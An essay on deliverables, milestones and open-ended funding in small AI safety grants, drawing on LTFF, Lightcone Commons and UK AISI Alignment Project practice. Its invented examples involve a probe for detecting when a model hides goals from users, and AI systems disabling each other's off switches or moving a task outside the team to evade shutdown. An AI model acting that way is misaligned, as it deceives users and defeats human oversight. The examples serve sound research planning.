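# Deliverables and milestones in AI safety grant applications

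## How small AI safety grants are requested and judged

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies, universities and nonprofit institutes do much of this research, but some of it depends on small philanthropic grants to individuals and new groups, often just enough to cover one person's salary for a few months. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made such grants from 2017 to 2026. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations from the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. People often advise applicants to funds like this one to state what they will produce and when someone can check on it. Others reply that early research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) can't be planned that way.

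Of these two invented requests for the same money, only the second includes deliverables and a milestone. One applicant writes, "Please pay my salary for six months so I can think about how to detect deception in language models." Another writes, "Please pay my salary for six months so I can test whether a deception detector built for one language model also works on four others, publish the results and the code, and send you what I have after three months so we can decide whether the rest of the plan still makes sense."

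The results and the code in the second request are *deliverables*, outputs that the applicant says the grant will produce. The end of month three is a *checkpoint*, a date on which the applicant or funder reviews the work and decides whether to continue, change or stop. Nothing in particular has to be finished by then. If the applicant had promised results on two of the four models by that date, those results would be a *milestone*, meaning a result due by a stated date that the funder can use to judge progress. A researcher who doesn't know what the work will turn up can honestly agree to a checkpoint, but not to a milestone.

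The first applicant wants an *open-ended grant*, which pays for a person's time in a research area without fixing any output in advance. That fits *exploratory research*, where the researcher expects the questions and methods to change. Neither applicant has offered a *theory of change*, an account of how the work would lead to the result the funder cares about. A detector that works on five models does not yet reduce risk, and someone has to explain how it would. A funder with doubts about either applicant could use *staged funding*, paying for two months and making the other four depend on a review.

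### Who asks, and why they have to write it down

Most of the people who sent the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) requests like these had no institution behind them. The fullest account of how the fund dealt with them is its *Ask Us Anything* (2020), a public question session that its managers held from 4 to 7 December. One questioner noted that all but one of the fund's November 2020 grants went to individuals. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, answered that without the LTFF there would be a big gap in funding. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many private donors avoided funding individuals because they could not deduct the gift from their taxes.

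Another manager, Adam Gleave, said that many of the individual grants paid for one-off projects or career transitions, such as retraining from one research field to another. Gleave thought that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while mentoring new staff properly, so they could not take on all the capable people available. A new organisation may likewise need $25,000 for a pilot project before anyone has a reason to trust it with more.

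An employer who hires an unproven person can watch the work and step in. But Gleave pointed out that probation periods take up supervisors' time and firing people hurts morale, so employers tend to pass over candidates who might turn out either very good or not good at all. A grant lets such a person build a portfolio instead. The LTFF, however, could not supervise its grantees. Its managers in 2020 were five volunteers, who said that many of their grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation. They had to rely on an application, some references and perhaps a conversation.

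The written plan was only one part of that evidence. Asya Bergal, also a manager, said she judged people from other technical fields by whether their earlier work was impressive by that field's standards, their academic credentials, and what their references said. She put a lot of weight on whether the proposal made sense and showed an understanding of the topic, and on her impression after talking to the person. For newcomers, she expected most of the value to come from the person rather than the project, since someone who turned out to be good might do safety research for a whole career.

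A deliverable can therefore serve as evidence about the applicant. If a career changer proposes to test a detector on four models, the funder may not care much about the results, but the proposal still shows whether the applicant can pick a question that fits into six months. The first of the two invented requests gives a stranger no way to tell. Some funders prefer other evidence of an applicant's ability. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* (2026), a funder who gives mostly in sums under $50,000 reports having preferred people already seen doing good work over people with good applications. An applicant the funder has never come across can't offer that evidence.

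### One application through the LTFF

Suppose the second applicant has a doctorate in physics and applied to the LTFF in late 2020. The fund was then giving out about $1.5 million a year, in rounds of roughly $500,000. Its managers described the application as lightweight. They screened every proposal before looking at any closely, and many of those they rejected at this stage had little to do with the long-term future. Proposals that passed got a deeper investigation, along the lines Bergal described.

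Managers then rated each grant from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact, and the fund averaged the ratings. As of December 2020, an application needed an average of 2.5. (The fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes an earlier, looser method, a mixture of independent voting and discussion until the managers agreed.) With averaging, one manager's strong support or objection could decide the outcome. If four of the five managers gave the physicist's project a 2 and the fifth gave it a 5, the average would be 2.6 and the grant would pass, even though four of the scores were below 2.5. If one of those four gave it −3 instead, the average would drop to 1.6 and the grant would fail.

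The managers did not mention giving a separate score for how definite a plan was. A list of deliverables could help only by convincing someone that the work was more likely to matter or to get done.

In April 2019 the managers' votes produced what were formally recommendations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed EA Funds, still had to check that each grant fitted its charitable purposes before paying it. The managers described no routine review partway through a grant, so our physicist would have been adding the three-month checkpoint voluntarily, and its usefulness would have depended on whether a manager found time to read the note.

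The fund also did not write milestones for its grantees. In December 2020, a questioner asked whether the managers made forecasts about their grants or wrote down in advance what they would want to see after a certain number of months. Habryka said they historically had not. He had tried forecasting in his work on LessWrong, a discussion site, and usually needed five to ten hours to produce a set of forecasts that felt useful for judging performance. He said it also took a lot of time to get five rather disagreeable people to agree on wording that made sense to all of them. According to another answer, managers did informally note what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea.

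Habryka's hours seem to me the best practical argument in the whole session for leaving this job to applicants.

If a small grant is to have checkable outputs, the applicant can name them with the least effort, because they have only one project to think about and already know it well. A fund would have to spend hours doing this for every grant it made.

CEA required every grantee to submit a progress report as part of its due diligence, to document how the grantee had spent the money. The managers also informally reviewed some past grants, mainly ones that had been controversial or seemed to have gone especially well or badly. A grantee's work was evaluated in detail only if the grantee applied for a renewal.

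The standard rose when a grantee applied for renewal. Gleave explained this by *hits-based giving*, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few large successes may make up for the rest. A funder who works this way can take a chance on a first grant, but has no reason to fund something again when it is clearly not working. The physicist could therefore have missed every promised output without any consequence that the managers mentioned, until applying for a second grant. Whether the code had been published would then have been among the first things to check. Gleave expected most grants not to be renewals, so many grantees would never have faced that check.

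The fund published lists of its grants, called *payout reports*, often with a manager's reasons for funding them. In the report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out. That comes to about 20 grants a month at an average of some $37,000, and to roughly six times the yearly spending of 2020. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those not rejected at the desk, which means about a quarter were rejected at the desk. The median response time was 29 days.

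### Where applicants stand now

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced on 11 August 2026 that they were closing it, so new applicants can no longer use this route. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons, including that many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017 and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. He also wrote that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally complex for CEA and took a disproportionate amount of time.

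About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applications and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor inside EA Funds. Applicants who had allowed the LTFF to share their applications did not need to apply again. The LTFF passed almost all of those applications to Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka runs. The LTFF was also still considering live applications itself.

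The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which opened on the day of the announcement with a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. In its launch post, EA Funds describes the funding as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to return little or nothing. According to EA Funds' page *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, and individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects can apply at any time.

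Neither page mentions milestones or deliverables. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports, but none had appeared by early December. The fund's public pages also did not include its application questions, so it is too early to know how Lundin's team weighs a definite plan against a promising person. The fund's tolerance of failure does not answer that question, because the LTFF took the same hits-based view in 2020 and its managers still wanted a proposal that made sense and set a higher bar for renewals.

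Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required sections: the applicant's current work, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants can structure the first three answers however they like. The form has no question about milestones, though the second section is an obvious place to describe a deliverable. Applicants can edit the form after submitting it, and the platform encourages them to revise the proposal if their plans change. This removes one drawback of being specific about exploratory work, at least until the funding decision, because an applicant who writes a plan in August can still change it in October.

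Evaluators on Lightcone Commons rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and how closely, as Habryka explained when he announced the platform in July 2026. The platform has no equivalent of the LTFF's 2.5 threshold. Recommendations from the first round were due around 23 October, and by mid-November the platform had announced that the grants were decided. The second round should finish around 23 January 2027. Some applicants may hear sooner, because funders can give selected people a budget to make small grants immediately, at their own discretion.

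Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* warns that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, and that few signs of a good grant are both reliable and hard to game. A promised paper is easy to game because making the promise takes no effort. Evaluators also have little time to find out more. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the latest round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses the same ranking method as Lightcone Commons. Each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications. That averages about nine minutes per application, before subtracting time for meetings.

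Mowshowitz spent well over the 30 hours and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons reduces the work by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their fields, and its staff give each application a star rating beforehand. An applicant the evaluators don't know should still expect a quick first reading, and should put the question, the intended output and the reason it matters where a hurried reader will find them.

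## The case for naming outputs and checkpoints

A funder who tells applicants to be concrete may want an output, a theory of change, a test of success or a schedule. An applicant can supply any one of these without the others. Small AI safety funders have mostly asked for a theory of change. The UK government's alignment fund went much further and tied monthly payments to milestones.

### What the funders asked for

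In an early call for applications, the Long-Term Future Fund gave four examples of projects it might support, mostly with grants of $10,000 to $100,000. One was to spend a few months on an unsolved question about alignment or strategy and then "produce a few blog posts or videos". Another was to build a web app that might ease an operations bottleneck at organisations working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). The other two, which had no fixed output, were a few months of learning a field such as microeconomics and a year of testing an idea that might grow into an organisation. Even for the blog posts, the fund didn't ask for a date or an exact number.

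In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, someone asked how long an application should take. The first answer was 30 to 60 minutes, provided the applicant had already thought carefully about the project's "route to value" and its roadmap. Anyone who hadn't should add the time needed to develop the project. The estimate then rose to between one and four hours. An applicant could have both a route to value (a theory of change) and a roadmap (the order of the work) without promising anything by a particular date.

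The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community's own projects, gave similar advice in January 2024. It listed an unclear theory of change as a common mistake and said that applicants very rarely think too much about their path to impact.

The LTFF came closest to requesting a milestone when its application form required applicants to state their project's goal, its path to impact, and "how will you know if you've achieved it". Applicants had to give a test of success but not a date. *Grant applications and grand narratives* quotes the same question from the form of another funder, Lightspeed Grants.

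The person who quoted the question had applied to both funds and never liked it, because it seemed to require a grand story about reducing the risk of catastrophe. Their own projects were narrow, such as giving nutrition tests to vegans in the effective altruism movement to see whether there was a problem. That project had an obvious output, the test results, and an obvious endpoint, but linking the results to humanity's survival was hard. Advice to be concrete doesn't much help applicants who can already describe their work concretely but get stuck on the theory of change.

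In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), the fund's managers discussed at length what they liked and disliked in applications, and none of them asked for milestones. The fund didn't mention milestones or deliverables in its call for early 2025 either. On an older application page, EA Funds told people that applying was "fast and easy". *Our grantmaking process* describes how ARM Fund, a related fund for reducing risks from AI, chose its grants. Its managers were most excited by applicants with "a concrete vision" of how their work would reduce risk, but they would also fund a project with a vaguer case if it seemed good enough.

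An applicant who sent any of these funds a month-by-month schedule was giving them more than they had publicly asked for.

### Why a plan helps

A plan shows whether a stranger can pick a manageable question and whether they know the field. In the 2023 session, one manager said that someone proposing work on adversarial robustness (keeping AI systems reliable when people feed them inputs designed to fool them) should know that academics have already studied it heavily, and should be able to explain why their project is different or better. The manager found it concerning when applicants didn't know about earlier work.

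The project didn't have to be original, though. An applicant could justify it by arguing explicitly that people had spent only two years of full-time work on a question that deserved at least ten.

A plan also lets the funder judge whether the work is feasible and what it should cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how advanced AI systems can cooperate for everyone's benefit, says in its *Proposal Writing Guidelines* that it can't evaluate a description that is too vague. It wants a concrete plan even in the short pre-proposal, and it tends to reject proposals that bundle loosely connected projects. A detailed method doesn't replace a theory of change, though. The foundation's reviewers often see well-written proposals that don't make clear why the project would matter to society.

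The foundation recommends that applicants consider the Heilmeier Catechism while they write. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, used this list of questions to judge research proposals. In paraphrase, they are:

1. What are you trying to do? Explain it without jargon.
2. How do people do it today, and where does that fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you expect it to work?
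4. Who cares, and what difference will it make if you succeed?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the mid-term and final exams that will show whether you have succeeded?

Question 4 of DARPA's Heilmeier Catechism asks for a theory of change, and the mid-term exam in question 8 is a milestone if it has a date. DARPA funds programmes that cost far more than one person's salary, but someone applying for six months' pay can answer most of the questions in one sentence each.

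Short answers also suit small funders. One manager estimated in 2023 that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of around 1.5 full-time staff. At that pace, staff had little time to work out what a vague application was proposing. A named output gives the funder something to check if the grantee asks for a renewal.

The evidence that a plan keeps researchers from drifting is weaker. Adam Gleave, one of the managers in 2020, thought it was hard for people to do great work independently and saw huge advantages in the structure and mentorship of an organisation. In 2023 a manager asked about junior researchers in AI governance wanted to see good mentors and experience of independent research, because applicants with these were less likely to become "directionless and/or depressed". Neither manager claimed that a written schedule would have the same effect. A date in an application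 is easy to ignore when nobody is waiting for the work, so a checkpoint probably helps most when the researcher has to send something to a particular person who will read it.

### The Alignment Project's terms

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on risks from advanced AI, built that kind of supervision into its grants. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists, offering between £50,000 and £1 million per project. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants began with an expression of interest that allowed up to 500 words on deliverables and timeline, the same as for the research problem, and 200 on the budget.

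Reviewers used five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether the work was "actionable", and whether the team and its resources were likely to deliver. Feasibility required defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, with a realistic timeline and budget. Actionable work needed "clear, tangible outputs" and an account of how the findings would reach people who could use them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that applicants had to pass all five criteria, so someone with an excellent idea but no tangible output should have failed. The LTFF's managers instead gave each grant a single overall score, so a strong idea or person could make up for a thin plan.

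Shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert the institute assigned to them. A separate panel assessed the final version, so sponsors couldn't argue for proposals they had helped write.

The institute paid successful applicants monthly, after they had done the work, and only if they submitted milestone-based reports. In exceptional cases it would consider one payment in advance. Grantees would typically have a monthly call with their sponsor, and the amount of reporting depended on the size and length of the project. At the end they had to submit a final report, which the institute would use to check "whether all agreed outcomes have been met". A grantee who couldn't finish had to tell the institute as soon as possible. After a formal review, the funders could end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless the grantee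 had valid reasons.

A person living on such a grant would have to work for a month before the first payment. In practice the institute paid a host organisation, and the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host. Independent researchers could apply, and the institute would usually pair them with a host. But it warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. These terms suited people who already had an employer and a record, and many of the LTFF's applicants had neither.

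The institute accepted papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as outputs, and had no preference between theory and experiment. None of these requires a positive result, so a paper showing that a method fails should qualify. But the final review compares the work with the agreed outcomes, so it is much safer to promise a test of a deception detector on four models than a detector that works on four models.

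According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or very roughly £450,000 each. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute announced plans to reopen applications in summer 2026. It later withdrew those plans and said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. The 2025 terms are therefore an example of what a strict funder may ask for, but the programme is not currently open to applications.

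### A vague request, rewritten

Suppose an applicant starts with one sentence, "I would like six months' salary to study deception in language models." The version below is invented, including its prices and thresholds.

> Some researchers detect lies with a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity while it writes. They often train probes on simple false statements. I want to find out whether such a probe also detects when a model hides something to reach a goal. If it doesn't, companies that use probes to monitor their models could miss the most dangerous cases. In the first two months I will train a probe on one publicly downloadable model, check that it detects new examples of simple lies, and then test it on 200 conversations. In half of them the model hides something from the user, so guessing would get about 50% right. I will send you the score by the end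 of month two. If it is above 60%, I will spend the other four months on three more models. If it is 60% or lower, I will stop testing, take one month to write up where the probe fails, and return the last three months' salary ($18,000). Either way I will publish the conversations, the code and a report. Six months would cost $40,000, of which $36,000 is salary and the rest is computing. For $13,000 I could do the first two months and publish a shorter report. The biggest weakness is that the model may detect that the conversations are staged and behave differently. I have also never trained a probe before.

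The milestone commits the applicant to running the test by the end of month two, but not to any particular result. The 60% threshold is a stopping rule. With 200 conversations, a probe guessing at random would score above 60% well under 1% of the time, so the applicant is unlikely to spend four more months on a fluke. A stricter applicant might demand 80%, because a company couldn't do much with a detector that is wrong four times in ten. The right threshold depends on what the funder wants to learn. The applicant should choose it before seeing the score, because afterwards it's very tempting to decide that 57% is promising.

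The check on simple lies is meant to make a negative result useful. If the probe catches simple lies but misses the hidden goals, other researchers learn something about the limits of this kind of probe, and they can use the 200 conversations to test their own probes. If the probe can't catch simple lies either, the applicant may just have trained it badly, and the report would be much less useful.

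The cheaper option lets a doubtful funder stage the funding instead of refusing.

The application is still weak on Heilmeier's second question, about how people do this today. A real applicant should name the closest published work and explain what it left open. The LTFF manager wanted the same from people working on adversarial robustness. The application is only about 240 words, so there is room to add this.

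At $40,000, the project would be below the Alignment Project's usual minimum. A larger version would need a carefully written stopping rule, because under those terms stopping early could look like failing to complete the project. The institute doesn't normally negotiate its funding agreement, so the applicant would have to put the rule into the project plan during the weeks with the sponsor. Ending after month three would then be one of the agreed outcomes.

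### Polish and false promises

Funders who reward good plans may end up rewarding skill at writing them. In the 2020 session, a questioner described an arms race in which applicants to most funders spend more and more time polishing because it works. The Long-Term Future Fund answered that once a project was well developed, further polishing probably wouldn't improve its chances. The questioner replied that applicants would keep polishing unless they knew this, and suggested publishing a recommended writing time and some successful applications. The fund was already planning changes like the first suggestion but had no plans to share applications.

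The EA Infrastructure Fund later gave its applicants that kind of guidance. It recommended one to two hours of writing, not counting time spent developing the plan, and a total of 2,000 to 5,000 characters. That is roughly 350 to 850 words, compared with up to 1,200 for the three main statements in the Alignment Project's first stage. The Infrastructure Fund also asked applicants to focus on substance and be honest about weaknesses instead of trying to sell the project.

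A low word limit makes polishing less worthwhile, but it doesn't stop applicants from making false promises. Asking for weaknesses helps more, because a manager who knows the field can often tell whether an applicant has named the real problem with a project or a harmless one. The invented applicant raised a real problem with staged conversations, and a reader who had already thought of it would trust the rest of the plan a little more. It also helps if applicants promise only what they control. A manager can easily check whether the 200 conversations and the code are online in month six, and publishing them doesn't depend on the score.

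Payment in arrears makes missing a milestone expensive, but it also gives researchers a good reason to promise very little and pick milestones they are almost sure to reach. A research sponsor who spends several weeks on a proposal has a fair chance of noticing this, but a part-time manager at a small fund, with a page of text and perhaps one reference, will find it much harder.

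## The case for leaving exploratory research open

An applicant with a deception detector can promise to test it without promising a particular score, because the research question is already clear. In much of alignment theory, researchers are still working out what question to ask. Several argue that fixing outputs in advance would leave out the most valuable part of their work or push them towards something easier.

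### Results nobody can name in advance

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who had received several LTFF grants, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that people working on alignment lack both answers and "the right frames for thinking about the problems". He compared the field to optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations because nobody agreed on methods or even on which phenomena to explain. Finding the right frame is therefore a central part of the job, and applicants can't describe that frame before they have found it.

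In the discussion under Richard Ngo's retrospective *What just happened?* (2026), a critic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a simple theory. Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, replied that people could have said the same about physics before Newton and about life before Darwin, so a subject may look messy only because no one has found the right concept yet.

That is a good reason not to set a deadline for a new concept, but a weaker reason to expect one. Much of the discussion was about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it reasons. One participant, whom a paper in the field credits with the paper's main result, called it an "extremely fun field" without much connection to the AI systems companies are now building. Another had the impression that it had produced little. Others answered that only a few people had ever seriously tried.

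Ngo and Wentworth disagree about what an applicant should write instead. In a follow-up post, also called *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that alignment researchers became less rational when they began to justify their work by its expected consequences. The future could go in so many ways that anyone can find a scenario in which their favourite project matters. If he is right, the theory of change that small funders ask for can itself mislead applicants.

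Wentworth thinks newcomers most often go wrong by having no idea how their work would help. He tells them to start from two questions, adapted from those the mathematician Richard Hamming asked his colleagues at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of applicants who could answer both clearly got funded.

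Wentworth's own applications took about a day each, but he had already published the reasoning behind them. He summarised Oliver Habryka's view that a successful alignment applicant typically had an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or work posted online that showed they understood the problem. Wentworth expected newcomers to rely mainly on the online work. Getting an open-ended grant could therefore take more writing than drawing up a list of milestones, with most of it done before the application.

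### Why easy problems win

Requiring fixed outputs may also change which problems people choose. Wentworth illustrates this in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. She correctly realises that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can spot errors. He produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks Bob is no closer to solving a problem that matters.

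Nobody in the story has to be dishonest. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and a funder renews everyone who has something to show after six months. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second manage this each time, then after two rounds about 32 people are still working on easy problems and most likely nobody is working on the hard ones. The funder never chose that outcome. (The percentages are invented.)

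Wentworth assumed that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and said he was not trying to convince those who disagree. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritising, since researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His story shows how a field could drift without anyone noticing, but a funder can't use it to judge whether Bob's project is a waste of money.

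Alice would still have stopped her project if she'd had an open-ended grant, and a funder looking for papers would still have found none. She might have had a better chance of another grant if she had written down why the problem was hard and the funder had counted that as a result.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the problem, gives a similar warning in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), published under the name tsvibt. He says researchers who work on the most important problems, which he calls "illegible", will find it harder to get money, mentors and collaborators. He suggests that they do some more legible work alongside, and that they notice when they are secretly hoping an idea is good because it might bring in funding.

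### What a good target costs

Habryka estimated that a useful set of forecasts would take five to ten hours for each grant. By 2023 the LTFF was making about 250 grants a year, so forecasts for all of them would have taken 1,250 to 2,500 hours a year, out of the perhaps 3,000 that its small staff worked.

The burden on an applicant is much smaller. Ten hours spent writing targets is about 1% of six months' work, and even someone who changed direction every month and rewrote the targets each time would spend at most about 6%. The time required is therefore hardly a reason not to try. For an applicant doing exploratory work, the bigger risk is being held to a target that no longer makes sense.

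One participant in the 2020 question session suggested a quicker forecast. Managers would pick someone they trusted who was likely to hear about the project anyway, and predict whether, a year later, that person would rate their excitement about the grant at 7 out of 10 or higher. This takes a few minutes and works for exploratory research because nobody has to guess what the researcher will find. However, it gives the researcher no guidance, and the rating comes too late to improve a six-month grant.

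### Betting on the person

Sometimes the funder mainly wants to find out whether someone is good at research. A guest manager at the LTFF described grants of about six months for people who wanted to try alignment research, with more support if they seemed to do well. The fund normally paid 70% of what the person could have earned in industry, mostly to deter people who only wanted the money. It might pay 100% to someone who would otherwise have earned $50,000, and less than 70% to someone who would have earned $300,000.

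On an exploratory grant, the project is a test of the researcher. If the project fails for a good reason and the researcher explains the failure well, the funder may learn more than from a routine success. In the comments on his 2021 post, Wentworth told a reader who planned to work on AI safety for eight weeks before applying for a grant that 12 to 16 weeks was more realistic. He also said that writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results, because it made a mistaken rejection much less likely.

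Someone suggested to an LTFF manager that the fund should back anyone above a certain level of talent. The manager replied that the fund weighed talent heavily and sometimes paid for work it found less exciting to support a person's career. But the manager wouldn't fund on talent alone, because alignment was a young field and amateurish work might put off capable outsiders who came across it.

A critic of current funding wanted young researchers to be able to propose spending three years thinking about alignment from scratch and ask for one year's salary. Even this open-ended request included a review after the first year, before any renewal. The same critic objected to a doctoral fellowship that required a technical specification of the research, because nobody can yet specify the ideas the fellowship should fund. A funder in the discussion doubted that long stipends would work without mentors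 and some way for researchers to get useful feedback.

### Room to change the plan

Funders already allow more freedom than many applicants assume. A guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund wrote that EA Funds held some grantees closely to their project but would probably have let others deviate. It funded some people for a range of projects, or for "whatever that person thinks would be best". It also made grants solely for working out what to do next, so someone could ask for a few weeks' pay to develop ideas and then apply for a larger sum to carry one out. The account was informal, and the manager expected most of it to apply to the LTFF too.

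MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, has asked participants for a detailed plan while allowing them to depart from it. For its *Research Plan* (2024), participants wrote two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours. MATS modelled the exercise on its idea of a perfect LTFF application. Of the 100 points available, 40 were for theory of change, 20 for the threat the project addressed, and 40 for planned activities and outputs, which had to be specific, measurable and tied to a timeline.

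MATS told participants that their work could deviate somewhat from their plan, and asked them how the timeline might change if the research didn't succeed. The mentor's judgement counted most in deciding who went on to a later, grant-funded phase, and anyone whose project changed significantly during that phase might need to contact the LTFF. MATS wanted the plan to make people think critically about their projects, which it can do even if the researcher abandons it a month later.

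Some funders also make room for unusual projects in the way they choose grants. Zvi Mowshowitz told applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that one excited evaluator can be enough, whereas the LTFF averaged its evaluators' scores, so a project with one enthusiast also needed at least lukewarm support from the others. But Mowshowitz also warned that SFF applicants needed a registered charity, which many independent researchers don't have.

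In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS explained why he gave money to another research programme, which supports "blue sky" alignment work that existing institutions neglect. He still thought MATS had the better overall portfolio. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also calls for sustained investment in independent, exploratory research. A funder that wants exploration can still give through a programme with strict terms. UK AISI lists £5.6 million from OpenAI among the contributions to the Alignment Project, which pays grantees only if they submit milestone-based reports.

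### A theorem by month six

In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, a mathematician asks for six months' salary to study teams of AI systems that people need to be able to switch off. The mathematician calls a system "correctable" if it never interferes with its own off switch, and hopes to prove that people can always switch off every member of a team of correctable systems. The funder makes the proof a milestone due at the end of month six.

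In week three the mathematician thinks of a team of two systems, A and B. Each leaves its own switch alone but disables the other's. Both are correctable under the definition, yet people can't switch off either. This disproves the theorem, so the mathematician can't meet the milestone. But the funder has learned that testing systems one at a time doesn't show whether people can switch off a team.

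The mathematician could still meet the milestone by changing the definition of a correctable system to require that it never interfere with anyone's switch. Assuming that switches work unless a team member interferes, the proof then takes one line, and the theorem is valid but almost trivial. A comment on *Alignment is almost exactly opposite of abstract math?* makes the general point that readers can check whether the mathematics in an alignment paper is valid, but have a much harder time checking whether it has anything to do with reality.

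The new definition also has a gap. Just before people press the switch, A could pass its unfinished task to a computer outside the team. Every switch would work, but the task would continue. The mathematician can now ask whether pressing the switch has to stop the machine or the task, which is a better question than the one in the application. This question may be the most useful result of the six months, and neither side could have written it into the grant agreement.

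### Checkpoints for what the researcher has learned

The mathematician still needs to decide what to do first, and the funder needs a way to follow the work. Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, suggests a rule that helps with both, which is to start with whatever gives the most information per hour about whether the project will fail. He used to do the easy parts first, and then often met an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before he changed his approach, and finished a project every four months on average afterwards, though he made other changes too.

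One of his methods gives each step a failure rate. Suppose a step takes time t and succeeds with probability p, and a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment while the work is going on. Then p = e^(−λt), which gives

λ = ln(1/p) / t

and the researcher should begin with the step that has the highest λ.

To prove the theorem, the mathematician has to check that it holds for teams of two and develop a method of proof that covers teams of any size. Suppose the check takes two weeks and has a 50% chance of success, while developing the method takes 16 weeks and has a 40% chance. The check should come first, even though the method is more likely to fail, because the failure rate λ is about 0.35 per week for the check and 0.06 for the method. If the check fails, the mathematician avoids 16 weeks of wasted work.

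Steinhardt warns that people can't estimate such probabilities well. That hardly matters here, because the check would still come first even if it had only a 15% chance of failing. A grantee who has promised the theorem has a reason to put off the check, since it may show in week three that the promise can't be kept.

Instead of the theorem, the mathematician could offer checkpoints on these terms:

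> I will send you two or three pages at the end of months two, four and six. I will include any definition I have made precise enough for another mathematician to tell whether a given system meets it, and any counterexample to an earlier definition or claim. If I have abandoned a line of work, I will explain why it failed and which similar attempts would fail for the same reason. I will also tell you what I plan to do next and what would make me stop. If I have none of these results after two months, I will say so, and you can keep the other four months' salary.

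By month two the mathematician would have the first definition and the example of A and B. By month four the mathematician could explain in writing that the original theorem was given up because any definition based only on switches will miss a task that moves elsewhere.

The written reason needs the most care. Steinhardt points out that one failed attempt usually rules out only a tiny share of the ways to carry out an approach, and that feeling less motivated after a few failures doesn't rule out any of them. A useful explanation identifies what the failed attempts had in common. Benson-Tilsen advises researchers to break many proposals, including their own, and to generalise boldly from each failure. For example, they might conclude that no proposal can work unless it has some particular feature, and then try to refute that conclusion.

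### Exploration or drift

"Exploratory" can also describe work with no direction. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, tells researchers in *My Research Process* (2025) to be ruthless about dropping weak directions, but warns that people who keep switching without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post worried that the field could spend too long on conceptual agendas and get little done. The commenter knew of established researchers in other fields who stayed out of AI safety because they found it hard to measure progress there.

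Checkpoints based on learning can expose some of this drift. A person who has read widely for two months and changed topic three times will struggle to produce a precise definition, or to explain what was wrong with the earlier topics. The funder can also compare successive notes. If the grantee doesn't mention the month-two plan in the month-four note, or drops it without giving a reason, the funder should ask what happened before paying for more.

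Someone who works steadily on something that doesn't matter is harder to catch. The mathematician could write neat definitions and counterexamples for years without saying anything about real AI systems, and could easily invent weak proposals and then refute them. Each note would look like progress, as Bob's toy results did. So an exploratory applicant still needs to answer Wentworth's questions. Applicants may not know what they will find, but they can say which problem they are working on and why it matters.

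The fund also needs someone who can judge the notes. Deciding whether a counterexample is deep or trivial is harder than checking that code is online, and may take a reader who knows the field an afternoon. A small fund without such a reader could ask the applicant to name one, preferably a researcher with no stake in the project. The reader would agree in advance to read the note at month two and tell the fund whether the next four months are worth paying for.

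## What grant records and funding studies show

Applicants can use the fund managers' reasons in the LTFF's payout reports to judge whether naming an output helps win funding. It is harder to tell whether naming one helps the research, and most of the evidence comes from economists' studies of biologists, energy projects and people running a simulated lemonade stand.
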